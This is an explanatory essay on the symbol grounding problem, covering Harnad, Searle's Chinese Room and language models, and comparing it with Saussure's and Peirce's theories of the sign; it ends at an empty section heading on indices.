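# The Symbol Grounding Problem and the Sign Models of Peirce and Saussure

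## What does it mean for a machine's symbols to be ungrounded?

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how the symbols an artificial system manipulates could mean something to the system, or within it, and not only to the people who read them. The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the question its standard form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), where he asked how any symbol gets a meaning if the system has only symbols to go on and each one leads only to more symbols.

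The question is about both machines and signs in general. Ferdinand de Saussure, a Swiss linguist, and Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher, each developed an account of what a sign consists of well before digital computers existed. They disagreed over whether the thing a sign stands for is part of the sign. Harnad had in mind programs that follow hand-written rules. Language models, neural networks trained to predict text, have since revived the dispute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still "deeply divided" over whether such a model understands the text it processes and produces.

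### Symbols that a program handles by their shape

In ordinary speech a symbol already stands for something. Harnad takes the word from the theory of computation, where it has a thinner sense (and one quite unlike Peirce's): a formal symbol is a token that a system manipulates by rules that respond only to its shape, never to its meaning. Harnad's definition of a symbol system lists eight properties, and a toy program is enough to show all of them. Its memory holds two strings and a rule, in which x, y and z are blanks that any token can fill:

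```
P a b
P b c
if P x y and P y z, add G x z
```

When the program runs, it matches the last token of the first string to the middle token of the second by shape and adds the string "G a c". The letters are arbitrary physical tokens. The program manipulates them by an explicit rule, which is itself a string of tokens stored in memory and depends only on the tokens' shapes. The program only combines and recombines tokens, which are either atomic, like "a", or composite, like "P a b". These are the first seven properties. The eighth is that someone must be able to interpret the whole system by assigning meanings to the tokens so that the strings and the operations on them make sense together.

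If P means "is a parent of", G means "is a grandparent of", and the small letters name Ann, Ben and Cara, then the program has worked out that Ann is Cara's grandparent. But the small letters could equally name the numbers 7, 6 and 5, with P meaning "is one more than" and G meaning "is two more than". The same run then shows that 7 is two more than 5. Both readings are consistent and come out true, and nothing in the program determines which is correct. Fewer readings would fit a larger program, but even if only one did, a reader would still have to supply it.

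Philosophers call meaning derived when an interpreter gives it to the marks. Intrinsic meaning is meaning that a state has in its own right, as a person's thought about a grandmother seems to have without anyone else interpreting it. Harnad (2003) compares a word on a page with a word in a head in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, an encyclopedia entry that shares its title with his earlier paper. The word on the page connects to its object only through somebody's mind, while the word in the head connects through whatever means the brain has of picking out the object. A word in a running computer could in principle resemble either, since a computer, like a brain and unlike a page, is doing something. Harnad argues that the numerals in a working desk calculator have no more intrinsic meaning than the numerals in a sum written on paper.

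The definition is deliberately strict. A thermostat that lights the furnace below 70 degrees behaves in accordance with a rule, but it is not a symbol system because the rule is not written out anywhere in it. Harnad also excludes neural networks, arguing that their patterns of activity cannot be separated and recombined under a formal syntax. A colleague, Paul Kube, suggested that requiring explicit rules might be too strict, since this seems to exclude some kinds of Turing machine. Taken literally, the 1990 problem does not arise for language models, but few people now read it so literally. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023) argue that a model that computes over lists of numbers has the same problem as one that manipulates symbols. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) restates Harnad's question to cover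 statistical rules as well as logical ones.

### The Chinese Room

Harnad illustrates the problem with two examples, the first borrowed from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* by the philosopher John Searle (1980). Searle's immediate target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man ordered a hamburger, found it burned to a crisp and stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he did not eat it, although this is not stated in the story. It used a stored "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that such a machine literally understands the story. Searle called this position strong AI and set out to test it by imagining himself in the machine's place.

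Searle, who knows no Chinese, is locked in a room. People outside pass in a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for correlating it with the first, then a third with more English rules for handing back certain characters in response to certain others. Searle can follow the rules because they identify every character by its shape alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches "the script", "the story" and "the questions", the rules "the program", and the characters he hands back "the answers". They also pass in English stories with questions, and Searle answers these questions in the ordinary way. In time the rules become so good, and Searle so quick at following them, that nobody outside can tell either set of answers from a native speaker's.

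Searle's answers in Chinese are as good as his answers in English. But in English he knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while in Chinese he knows only that one squiggle comes after another. He has everything the computer has and doesn't understand Chinese, so if the computer has nothing more, it doesn't understand Chinese either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces this to two premises and a conclusion. If strong AI is true, there is a program that gives any system running it an understanding of Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. Therefore, strong AI is false.

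Nearly all the controversy is about the second premise and whose understanding should count. According to the systems reply, Searle is only a component, like a computer's processor, and the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rule books and scratch paper. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rules, do every step mentally and walk outdoors. The person would then contain the entire system and still not know the Chinese for "hamburger". Two critics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cole and Ned Block, argue that the result would be something like two persons in one head. Cole points out that if someone asked in Chinese what the speaker had for breakfast, the reply would not describe Searle's breakfast or draw on Searle's memories. This objection seems fair. Memorising the program shows that someone can contain every part of the system without understanding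 Chinese, but it does not rule out a second subject whose understanding Searle cannot report.

Another criticism targets the phrase "just a program". In David Chalmers's parody of the argument, recipes are only syntax, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe can never produce a cake. A running program, unlike one sitting on a shelf, is a physical process with causes and effects. Searle would answer that whatever those causes add comes from the hardware, since the same program could run on water pipes, or on a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. The two sides disagree about whether the organisation that all these machines would share could itself produce meaning, and the thought experiment mostly appeals to the reader's sense that it could not.

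### The dictionary

Harnad illustrates the problem with someone who has to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up a word and finds a string of characters, whose own entries consist of more characters. The entry for "zebra" amounts to "striped horse", which helps only a reader who knows what the characters for "stripe" and "horse" mean. This learner doesn't, so every lookup leads only to more characters the learner can't understand.

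Harnad calls this version difficult but not impossible. Codebreakers and students of dead languages do something close to it. They succeed because they already have a first language and some experience of the world, and can guess what an ancient scribe or an enemy government was probably writing about. They also count how often words occur.

In the second version, the learner must learn Chinese as a first language, again from the dictionary alone. The learner has no other vocabulary to translate into and no memory of a horse to match to a character. Harnad thinks this task is impossible, and that it is the one a purely symbolic model of the mind really faces. A footnote adds that a bigger library would not help, even if it held the entire body of Chinese literature, every computer program in it and anything else that people can put into symbols.

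That footnote has turned out to be the boldest claim in the paper, because training a language model comes fairly close to carrying out the experiment. In 1990 the claim rested on intuition, which is easier to share about a dictionary than about a library. A dictionary only lists which words can replace which, while a library also records what people go on to say after "horse" in millions of situations. One could reasonably wonder whether all those patterns carry traces of the world that produced them. Harnad has to reply that traces are not enough, because however rich the patterns are, the learner can only compare marks with other marks.

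### Connecting symbols to the world

Jerry Fodor and other defenders of the symbolic view of mind gave the obvious answer, that symbols get their meaning when the system is connected to the world "in the right way". The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, quoted in Rutgers' *Lecture 2 Quotes*, described roughly what this connection should achieve. On their definition, an expression designates an object if the system, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it.

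Harnad accepts that the symbols lack a connection to the world, but objects that the phrase "the right way" conceals nearly the whole problem. To connect "horse" properly, a system has to recognise horses at any distance and from any angle, and distinguish them from mules and donkeys. Anyone who could explain how it does so would have explained much of cognition. Harnad remarks that if the defining words in the dictionary already had such connections, one would hardly need the words they define. This does not refute Fodor, who could agree that the connection is hard to make and who wrote extensively in the 1980s and 1990s on what it must be. The disagreement is over what comes first. Many symbolists pictured a self-contained symbol processor to which an engineer later attaches a camera, whereas Harnad thinks that symbols have to develop from perception from the start, and proposes a design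 based on this view.

Searle rejects the robot reply, which holds that a program would understand if it were put in a robot with a television camera to see and limbs to act. He imagines the Chinese room inside the robot's head. Some of the Chinese characters coming in are now from the camera, and some of those going out drive the motors, but the person inside doesn't know this and still just matches shapes. Searle concludes that the sensors only supply more symbols. Fodor replied that a little man in the head is the wrong kind of causal connection between symbols and the world, and that it doesn't follow that no connection is right.

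Harnad accepts the Chinese Room as an argument against programs that only exchange text, but he disagrees with Searle about robots. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) argues that Searle can stand in for the computer because a computation is the same whatever carries it out. This is not true of sensing and moving, since a person who calculates what a camera's output should lead to has not turned light into a signal. Searle therefore cannot become the robot as he could become the program, and so cannot report from the inside that nothing means anything. Harnad counts the camera as part of the system, whereas Searle counts only what comes after it.

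### Searle's question and Harnad's

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish the grounding problem from the Chinese Room, though the two are often treated as the same. Searle asks about understanding, which he never explains, while Harnad asks how the symbols inside a system could have meaning, whether or not the system understands anything. Searle's argument applies to every program, including one that simulates a brain neuron by neuron, but Harnad's applies only to symbolic systems. Harnad also regards the grounding problem as solvable. Searle is not entirely pessimistic either. He holds that brains are machines and that an artefact with the causal powers of a brain could think, but he denies that running a program could ever be sufficient for thought.

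The distinction is useful, though Harnad does not draw it as neatly in his writings. In the 1990 paper, he says that Searle's "intentionality", the property mental states have of being about something, is another name for the grounding problem. In the 2003 entry, he explains "ungrounded" by contrasting marks on paper with words that are consciously meaningful to someone.

### What "grounding" can mean

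A symbol is grounded when the system itself, rather than an outside interpreter, connects it to what it stands for. SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, moved virtual blocks in response to typed English. Its word "red" corresponded to a feature of those blocks, but the word was still ungrounded because Winograd had programmed that correspondence into the system.

Researchers have used "grounding" for several kinds of connection, which Coelho Mollo and Millière sort into five. Referential grounding is whatever connects a representation to its referent, the thing, property or event in the world that it is about. It connects both the word "Paris" and a map of Paris to the city, though perhaps by different means. Sensorimotor grounding links a word or concept to the system's own representations of perception and action, as when "football" is linked to the look of a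 pitch, the sound of a ball being struck and the movement of a kick. Relational grounding is the part of a word's meaning that comes from its relations to other words, as when a child who knows "unmarried" and "man" uses them to learn what "bachelor" means.

The other two senses are not part of Harnad's problem. Communicative grounding is what speakers do to make sure they understand each other. Epistemic grounding links a system's statements to a store of facts, such as the medical rules used by the diagnostic program MYCIN.

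The dictionary learner shows how the first three kinds of grounding differ. The learner has plenty of relational grounding, and could report that the character for "zebra" goes with those for "horse" and "stripe", but has no sensorimotor grounding. If Harnad is right, the learner also lacks referential grounding, though that takes a further argument, because sensorimotor grounding links symbols to images and movements inside the system, while reference has to reach something outside it. Harnad tends to treat sensorimotor and referential grounding as one, and in 2003 defines grounding as the capacity to pick out referents by interacting with the world unaided. Much of the later dispute comes from separating the two again.

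Reference is also narrower than meaning. "Tony Blair" and "Cherie Blair's husband" refer to the same man but differ in meaning. Sentences also contain many words, such as "if", that have no referent. Harnad therefore now confines the problem to content words, mostly nouns, verbs and adjectives. He estimates that these make up at least 95 per cent of the vocabulary, although grammatical words occur far more often in running text.

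### Grounded, but not necessarily understanding

A system could have grounded symbols and still understand nothing, or feel nothing. Harnad allowed for this from the beginning: a robot that could identify and describe everything its symbols refer to might still not have captured subjective meaning, although nobody could hope to get closer. In Harnad's 2003 entry, such a robot might live among people undetected for a lifetime and be a zombie, a being that behaves like a conscious person but experiences nothing. The 2024 paper accordingly claims that ChatGPT is deficient in two separate ways, because its words are ungrounded and it feels nothing when it produces them.

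Coelho Mollo and Millière go further and make no claim about whether a machine has understanding or a mental life. They say that grounded states may be a step towards understanding but are probably not sufficient for it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what anyone gains by showing that a model's words refer, if this does not count as evidence that the model understands. One answer is that the narrower question is easier to settle, because people don't need to agree on a theory of the mind before investigating whether a state stands in some specified relation to a thing in the world.

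Harnad also notes in a footnote that, strictly speaking, the problem arises only for models of cognition. If an engineer wants an automated dictionary and can build one with symbols alone, there is no reason to require that the symbols mean anything to the machine. An ungrounded system can still be a useful product even though it is a poor theory of how people think.

Even so, Harnad expected a lack of grounding to show in performance. Another footnote describes programs that answer questions about a scene perfectly well but turn out not to "know" that a telephone is still there after someone hangs up and leaves the room. Harnad attributed such errors to missing grounding and thought no number of extra rules would fix the problem. Current language models seldom make them, and Harnad admits that nobody can honestly claim not to be surprised by what ChatGPT does with text. He still calls it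 ungrounded, but that claim now has to rest on the argument from the dictionary.

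## What is a sign on Saussure's account?

Saussure's sign has two sides, a sound pattern and a concept, and both exist in the minds of speakers. Harnad, by contrast, asks what could connect a symbol to a thing in the world.

Saussure's account of the sign comes from *Course in General Linguistics* (1916), which he did not write himself. He lectured on the subject three times in Geneva between 1907 and 1911 and died in 1913. According to *Saussure's dichotomies and the shapes of structuralist semiotics* (Joseph, 2022), his colleague Albert Sechehaye collated the students' notes with Saussure's own, and another colleague, Charles Bally, drafted the text from them. Neither had attended the lectures, so some disputes about the theory depend on whether a phrase is Saussure's or the editors'.

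### Signifier and signified

For Saussure, a sign is a sound pattern, called the signifier, together with a concept, called the signified. The sound pattern is the impression that a sound leaves in the mind. It is distinct from the physical sound, since people can recite a poem silently without moving their lips. Saussure considers it naive to treat a language as a list of names for things, with *arbor* as the Latin label for a tree. That view assumes that ideas exist before there are words for them, and it makes the link between name and thing look far too simple. He keeps its idea that a linguistic unit has two sides, but replaces the spoken name with the sound pattern and the thing with the concept.

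The tree itself, the referent, is not part of the sign. The signified is more like a category, which includes countless individual trees and excludes everything else. Readers often miss this distinction, partly because of the drawings in the *Course in General Linguistics*. Joseph points out that a drawing of a tree first illustrates the thing, in the view Saussure rejects, and two pages later a nearly identical drawing illustrates the concept, in the view he holds.

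Saussure accepted that people use words to talk about things. Simon Bouquet, a French scholar of Saussure's manuscripts, quotes several of Saussure's notes on this in *Benveniste e a representação do sentido*. In one, Saussure grants that with words like "tree", "stone" and "cow", speakers are also aware of an outside object that the word applies to. He thought such words a crude and untypical case, and wrote that if an object could ever be what a sign is tied to, linguistics would stop being what it is. Joseph suggests that Saussure also left objects out of his model because he thought the relation between signs and things was a matter for psychologists and sociologists, whose expertise he lacked. His model is not meant to explain referential grounding.

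### Arbitrariness

Nothing in the idea of a sister calls for the sounds of the French word *sœur*. An ox is *bœuf* on one side of a border and *Ochs* on the other. This is what Saussure means when he calls the sign arbitrary: the link between signifier and signified has no natural basis. He does not mean that speakers can choose their words as they like. He also avoids calling words symbols, because a symbol in his sense is never wholly arbitrary. A pair of scales can symbolise justice, but a chariot could not simply take its place. (Peirce uses "symbol" for nearly the opposite, a sign that depends on convention or habit.)

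Saussure argues that words that imitate sounds don't undermine arbitrariness, because there are few of them and even these are partly conventional. A dog's bark is "bow-wow" in English and *ouaoua* in French. These words also change like other words. *Pigeon* comes from the Latin *pipio*, which imitated a bird's call, but it no longer sounds like one. Some words can be partly explained by other words. The French for nineteen, *dix-neuf*, combines "ten" and "nine", while *vingt*, "twenty", has no such parts. Joseph argues that this relative motivation mattered far more to Saussure than most readers realise, because Saussure thought the linguist's work was largely to find it. Relative motivation still only connects signs with other signs, and *dix* and *neuf* themselves remain arbitrary.

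Bouquet traces the claim about sounds to Plato and the American linguist William Dwight Whitney, among others. Saussure added that languages also differ in where one concept ends and the next begins. French uses *louer* both for renting a house from someone and for renting it out, whereas German has *mieten* and *vermieten*. Sanskrit has a separate grammatical number for two of something. Saussure argues that if words were labels for existing concepts, every word would have an exact equivalent in every other language. He describes thought without language as a shapeless mass, and sound as another. A language divides both at once, just as cutting the front of a sheet of paper also cuts the back. Since neither mass has divisions of its own, nothing outside the language determines the boundaries of a concept or the sound that expresses it.

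Commentators disagree about whether this second claim should be called "arbitrariness". Joseph uses the word only for the link inside the sign and treats the differing concepts as a connected but separate point. In *Is the arbitrary symmetrical?*, Sémir Badir (2017) also argues that only the signifier is arbitrary, and notes that the students drew a single arrow from sound pattern to concept where the editors printed arrows in both directions. But Bouquet cites a lecture of 12 May 1911, missing from the book, in which Saussure said that the idea of an arbitrary relation involves two relations, one between a sound pattern and its concept and the other between each sign and the rest of the system. This is good evidence that Saussure wanted the word to cover both, even if his editors obscured how they fit together.

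The examples prove less than Saussure claims. They show that languages draw boundaries between concepts in different places, but thought could still have plenty of structure before language. A French landlord, for example, knows who is paying the rent even though *louer* means both "to rent" and "to rent out". According to Joseph, Saussure did not infer that speakers of French and English think differently, and the argument is stronger if it concerns only the concepts that a language marks.

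### Value

A sign's value comes from its differences from the other signs of the same language. Saussure compares it to the value of a five-franc coin. To know what the coin is worth, someone has to know how much bread it buys and how it compares with a one-franc coin. Similarly, a word can be exchanged for something unlike itself, an idea, and compared with something like itself, another word. The exchange gives the word its signification, but its value also depends on the comparison.

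French *mouton* and English "sheep" can have the same signification, as when two people talk about an animal in a field. But they differ in value because English has a separate word, "mutton", for the meat, while French uses *mouton* for both the animal and the meat. If English speakers stopped using "mutton" and called the meat "sheep", the value of "sheep" would change even though its sound had not.

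Saussure makes the same point about French words for fear. If *redouter* ("dread") disappeared, its content would pass to its competitors, *craindre* and *avoir peur*. In the lectures he then gave an example that the editors left out but that Bouquet and Badir both quote. If French had no word *loup* for wolves, *chien* would mean wolves as well as dogs. So he meant the theory to apply even to animal names, where it is most tempting to think that the categories already exist in nature.

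He also compares language to chess. A knight means nothing to a player away from the board and the rules. Its role in the game makes it a knight, so if the piece gets lost, the players can replace it with any object, even one that looks nothing like a knight, as long as they give it the same value. Similarly, a person can write the letter t in several ways as long as readers do not confuse it with an l or a d. But chess illustrates only half of the theory, because a knight does not stand for anything, whereas a word, like a coin, can also be exchanged for something of a different kind.

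### Differences without positive terms

Saussure draws his most quoted conclusion from the notion of value: "in language there are only differences without positive terms". Two things usually differ because each has some character of its own. Two towers, for example, differ in height because each has a height. Saussure claims that signifiers and signifieds differ without having any such character.

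Saussure's evidence is clearest for sounds. Some French speakers pronounce r at the back of the mouth and others trill it with the tip of the tongue. He says he could even pronounce it like the ch in German *Bach* without causing confusion in French. He could not do so in German, which uses r and ch to tell words apart. Sounds still have physical properties, but French only requires that its r stay distinct from its other sounds. In Czech, the genitive plural *žen* ("of women") has no ending, and speakers recognise it only by its contrast with *žena* ("woman"). Saussure says the same of concepts, whose most exact characteristic is to be what the others are not.

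Saussure immediately qualifies the slogan by saying it is true only of the signifier and the signified considered separately. Their combination is "a positive fact", and the only kind of fact a language has. The positive fact is that one particular division of sound goes with one particular division of thought. The sound patterns of "father" and "mother" differ, and so do the two ideas, but he describes the complete signs as distinct and opposed to each other instead of merely different.

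In a manuscript that Badir quotes, Saussure is less confident and treats the pairing of one form with one idea as a fiction. The mind needs this fiction because it could not otherwise master so many differences with no fixed point among them. This is hard to reconcile with calling the pairing "a positive fact", though in both passages the differences between forms and the differences between ideas depend on each other. Saussure's system therefore involves more than relations between sounds. Harnad's dictionary learner can compare signifiers with one another but has no signifieds to go with them.

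### Langue, the shared system

Saussure distinguishes langue, the language as a shared system, from parole, what individuals do when they speak. He explains that when one person talks to another, a concept in the speaker's brain calls up a sound pattern, the brain sends an impulse to the vocal organs, and sound waves travel to the listener's ear. In the listener's brain, the sound pattern calls up the concept. Langue belongs to the part of this circuit where sound patterns are associated with concepts. The vocal organs are external to langue, just as telegraph equipment is external to Morse code.

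These associations exist in individual brains, but Saussure holds that language "is not complete in any speaker" and exists perfectly only in a community. He compares it to a storehouse that the members of a community fill by speaking. This is better than his comparison to a dictionary of which everyone has an identical copy, which does not fit well with his claim because someone with a complete copy would not need anyone else's. Each speaker has roughly the same signs, and general usage establishes their value.

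No single speaker can therefore fix a value. Joseph mentions being frightened as a boy by the shadows of a tree, an association that may affect what one person says but is not part of the signified of "tree". Speakers often introduce new usages in parole, but these enter langue only if the community adopts them. Even the community does not control langue deliberately. Latin *necare*, "kill", became French *noyer*, "drown", without anyone deciding that it should. Saussure expected that Esperanto, if it succeeded, would escape its inventor's control in the same way. For Saussure, meaning lies in a system that a community shares, and neither the object nor a speaker's private intention determines it.

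### Benveniste's objection

In a 1939 article, reprinted in *Problèmes de linguistique générale* (1966), the French linguist Émile Benveniste argued that this account contradicts itself. He accepts that a sign consists of a signifier and a signified but denies that the link between them is arbitrary. Saussure defines the signified as a concept and excludes the thing itself. He then calls the signifier arbitrary because it has no natural connection with the signified "dans la réalité" ("in reality"), and compares the French *bœuf* with the German *Ochs*. Benveniste replies that the comparison works only because both words apply to the same animal, so Saussure's argument relies on a third term, the thing, which he never acknowledges.

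Benveniste argues that if one consistently leaves out the thing, the link between sound and concept is necessary. French speakers learn the sound of *bœuf* and its concept together, and each always evokes the other. The mind contains no concepts without names, and it rejects sounds that carry no idea as foreign. Saussure's own comparison with a sheet of paper supports this. It is arbitrary only that one sign and not another applies to a given piece of reality. Benveniste compares this with the colour of mourning, black in Europe and white in China, which looks arbitrary to someone comparing the two customs from outside. He adds that if the values of signs are relative to one another, they also fix one another, which is a further kind of necessity.

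The article started a debate that lasted until 1949, mostly in the Copenhagen journal *Acta Linguistica*, as the Czech study *První debata o arbitrárnosti jazykového znaku* recounts. Bouquet defends Saussure by going back to the students' notebooks. They do not contain the words "dans la réalité", or a second phrase Benveniste relies on, that without arbitrariness value would contain an element "imposed from outside". The notes instead have "an absolute element", which Bouquet takes to mean one that does not depend on the other signs.

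This answer addresses the quotations, but Saussure did use the ox example in class. Bouquet thinks Saussure deliberately chose a simple case because he had not yet explained value to his students. Joseph admits that the example, as printed, conflicts with the theory of value because it suggests that French and German share a signified.

The argument does not need the example of the ox, however. French speakers could have used another sequence of sounds just as well for the concept of a sister, and we can see this without comparing languages or thinking of any actual sister. Benveniste's observation about speakers is also compatible with arbitrariness. An experienced driver cannot see a red light without thinking of stopping, although another colour would have worked. Epoché Magazine's *Emile Benveniste and Linguistic Necessity* explains that an utterance necessarily signifies something, but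 which concept it signifies is arbitrary.

Benveniste's argument is harder to answer when it concerns comparisons between languages. Anyone who says that *bœuf* and *Ochs* mean nearly the same needs some standard outside both languages. Bouquet suggests that the mass of thought that each language divides, rather than the world of objects, lies outside the sign. But if that mass has no divisions of its own, it is hard to see why two languages would have cut out nearly the same piece, whereas the existence of oxen would easily explain it. Benveniste recognised that this raised the old problem of how the mind comes to agree with the world, and thought that linguists would do better to leave it alone for the time being.

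## What is a sign on Peirce's account?

For Peirce, the three terms of the sign relation are the sign itself, the thing it stands for, and an effect that the sign produces. The ox that Benveniste found hidden in Saussure's argument would therefore have had a place in Peirce's from the start, as the thing the sign stands for.

Peirce worked on his theory of signs from the 1860s until shortly before his death in 1914, and never finished it. Marty (1997) collected dozens of his definitions of a sign, and the dated ones are from between 1865 and 1911. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs* divides the theory into an early account from the 1860s, one that he presented in lectures in 1903, and a last, incomplete one from 1906 to 1910. Much of the last account comes from letters, many of them to Lady Victoria Welby, an English writer on meaning. All three accounts have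 the same basic structure.

### Representamen, object and interpretant

One of Peirce's own examples is a weathercock. The weathercock is the representamen, the thing that signifies. (Peirce later went back to calling this the "sign".) Its object is the direction of the wind. If a sailor sees the weathercock and thinks that the wind is from the west, that thought is the interpretant. The sailor is the interpreter, who is not one of the three terms.

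In a letter to Lady Welby in December 1908, Peirce defined a sign as anything that is determined by an object and determines an effect upon a person, so that the object determines the effect through the sign. He called the words "upon a person" "a sop to Cerberus", a concession he made because he despaired of making his broader conception understood. In *Peirce's Theory of Signs*, Short (2007) takes the broader conception to include effects on animals, which respond to signs of predators and prey.

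"Determines" is obscure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests reading it as a constraint that the object puts on whatever is to represent it. In one manuscript, Peirce explains that a weathercock would not be a sign of the wind's direction unless the wind made it turn. Only some of the weathercock's features, such as the way it points but not its gilding, are part of how it signifies.

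Peirce denied that any combination of relations between two things amounts to a sign. Two such relations hold when the wind turns the weathercock and the weathercock catches the sailor's eye, but for there to be a sign, the weathercock must also make the sailor think about the wind. If the weathercock creaks and frightens a pigeon, the fright is an effect of the weathercock but not an interpretant, because it has nothing to do with the wind's direction. In a text that Marty dates to about 1906, Peirce therefore proposed to reserve "sign" for cases where the interpretant depends on the whole three-way relation. He suggested "quasi-sign" for a wider class, with the Jacquard loom, which weaves patterns from punched cards, as his example.

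An interpretant can be a feeling or an action as well as a thought. Peirce told Lady Welby in 1904 that in the broadest sense of "sign" the interpretant "is not necessarily a sign", and he later distinguished emotional, energetic and logical interpretants. The feeling a tune produces is an emotional interpretant, and the action an officer's command produces is an energetic one. A gardener who sees the weathercock swing to the north and covers the seedlings without thinking has interpreted the weathercock by acting. Logical interpretants include thoughts and, in Peirce's late work, habits, such as the gardener's readiness to protect plants whenever the wind blows from the north.

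### Icon, index and symbol

Peirce's 1903 classification, printed in *Collected Papers of Charles Sanders Peirce* (1994), divides signs by how they relate to their objects. An icon stands for its object by resembling it, through qualities it would have even if the object did not exist. Portraits and geometrical diagrams are icons. An index stands for its object because the object affects it, as fire produces smoke and the wind turns a weathercock. A symbol stands for its object through a law, usually an association of ideas, that leads people to interpret it in that way. Most words are symbols. A portrait would resemble its sitter and fire would cause smoke even if nobody interpreted them, but the word "smoke" is connected with smoke only because people interpret it that way.

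Peirce's symbols are also general. The word "the" appears about twenty times on an ordinary page, but it is one word, and Peirce calls each appearance a replica of it.

A single sign usually works in more than one of these ways. The weathercock is an index because the wind turns it, but it also resembles the wind by lying along the same line. Without the resemblance, it might show that the wind was blowing, but not from where. Peirce argues that every index involves an icon of a special kind, and that a weathercock can convey information only because it both picks out its object and represents something about it. The letters N, E, S and W underneath are symbols, and only by convention does a "west wind" blow from the west and not towards it. Peirce also classes a photograph as an index, even though it seems to be a plain icon, because light from the object produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia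 of Philosophy notes that by 1903 he doubted that anyone could find a pure icon or a pure index.

Symbols are also mixed. Peirce argues that real camels affect the word "camel" through the knowledge of camels that a speaker and a hearer share. The word "phoenix" has a similar connection to real descriptions of the phoenix, although the bird does not exist. But he warns that these slight effects on a symbol do not account for its significance. The word "camel" would not signify camels without the habit of interpreting it that way.

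Peirce combined the division into icon, index and symbol with two others to get ten classes of sign, and later planned sixty-six. Scholars still disagree about how the larger scheme was meant to work, and Short considers it incoherent. The three-way division does not depend on that scheme.

### Two objects and three interpretants

In his later work, Peirce gave every sign two objects. The immediate object is the object as the sign represents it, and the dynamic object is the object as it really is. If the weathercock has a stiff bearing, it may point due west while the wind blows from slightly south of west. Its immediate object is then a wind from due west, and its dynamic object is the actual wind. A sign can also be accurate but incomplete. In an example from the Peirce scholar James Liszka, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone strikes a half-full fuel tank, and the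 sound indicates only that the tank is not full. A gauge would indicate more, but both signs have the same dynamic object, the actual fuel level.

If people know objects only through signs, how could anyone compare a sign with the object as it really is? Peirce answered in a 1909 letter to the philosopher William James that a sign can only indicate its dynamic object, not express it, and leaves the interpreter to find out more by "collateral experience". The sailor can hold up a wet finger or watch the smoke from a chimney. These are signs of the same wind, so the sailor can use each to correct the others. Short points out that this explanation does not require anyone to compare signs with a reality known without them.

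People also need collateral experience to understand a sign at all. People can learn about an object from its sign, Peirce argues, but the sign "cannot furnish acquaintance with or recognition of that Object". He imagines two men looking out to sea. One remarks that "that vessel there" carries only passengers. If the other man cannot see a vessel, the remark is, for him, about the part of the sea that he can see. He first learns that someone with sharper eyes could see a ship there, and then that the ship carries only passengers. He can learn about the ship only because the remark connects it to something he already knows.

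Peirce also distinguished three interpretants, which he described to Lady Welby in March 1909. The immediate interpretant is the particular way a sign is fit to be interpreted, before anyone interprets it. A weathercock on an empty house has one, since anyone who could read it would take it to show a west wind. A dynamic interpretant is any effect the sign actually has as a sign, such as the sailor's decision to stay in harbour, and it differs from one occasion to the next. The final interpretant is the result every interpreter would reach after considering the sign sufficiently. For the weathercock, this would be the settled truth about the wind.

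The final interpretant gives Peirce a standard for judging actual interpretations, but it fits scientific inquiry better than daily life. Short objects that someone who hears "Duck!" has to respond correctly at once or not at all. He also sees no reason why people with different purposes should reach the same interpretation. A sailor wants to know whether to leave harbour and a gardener whether to expect frost, so they may agree that the wind is from the north but need different responses. Short therefore allows a sign to have a different final interpretant for each purpose, and presents this as a correction to Peirce.

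Short's correction also helps to distinguish misreading a sign from responding badly to a sign read correctly. A visitor who takes the weathercock's tail for its head has misread it. A sailor who reads it correctly but sets out into a rising gale makes the second mistake, because the response does not serve the purpose of getting home.

### The regress in the early theory

In his papers of 1867 to 1869, before he made these distinctions, Peirce held that all thought is in signs and that every sign must produce an interpretant that is itself a sign of the same object. On this view, the sailor's thought that the wind is in the west is a sign only if another thought interprets it, and that thought needs another to interpret it.

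The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why the series cannot end. If the sailor's fifth thought were the last, it would have no interpretant and so would not be a sign. The fourth thought would then lack a proper interpretant, so it would not be a sign either, and the same would be true of each earlier sign, back to the weathercock. The series has no beginning either, because every thought must also interpret an earlier thought of the same object. The Italian semiotician Umberto Eco later called this process "unlimited semiosis".

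Peirce willingly accepted the consequence. He was arguing, against Descartes, that people have no intuitions, by which he meant cognitions not determined by an earlier cognition of the same object. He answered the objection that meaning would never arise by comparing thought to motion. A moving body travels no distance at a single instant but does over a stretch of time, and meaning could likewise belong to a sequence of thoughts without belonging to any one of them. Short replies that this only asserts that the sequence has meaning, and he seems to be right. Motion over an interval is a change of position, but Peirce does not explain what the sequence of thoughts does that amounts to meaning.

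Short finds three flaws in the early theory. First, in the early theory thought never reaches an individual object, because every thought is general and reaches its object only through an earlier thought. Second, meaning is arbitrary, because a sign means whatever later thoughts take it to mean, so no interpretation could be wrong. Third, the theory never explains what meaning is, because it explains the meaning of each sign by another sign whose meaning also needs explaining. Harnad's dictionary learner has a similar problem, going from one unknown character to the next. Short illustrates the third flaw with the sentence "Possibilities pander to prodigious plentitude", which people could keep translating into French, German and other languages without ever giving it a meaning.

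Some readers have welcomed the endless series. In 1967 the French philosopher Jacques Derrida praised Peirce for going very far towards showing that nothing outside signs ends the passage from one sign to the next. Short accepts that Peirce's early papers contain the idea, but argues that he gave it up in stages between 1877 and 1907.

### Indices and the start of the series

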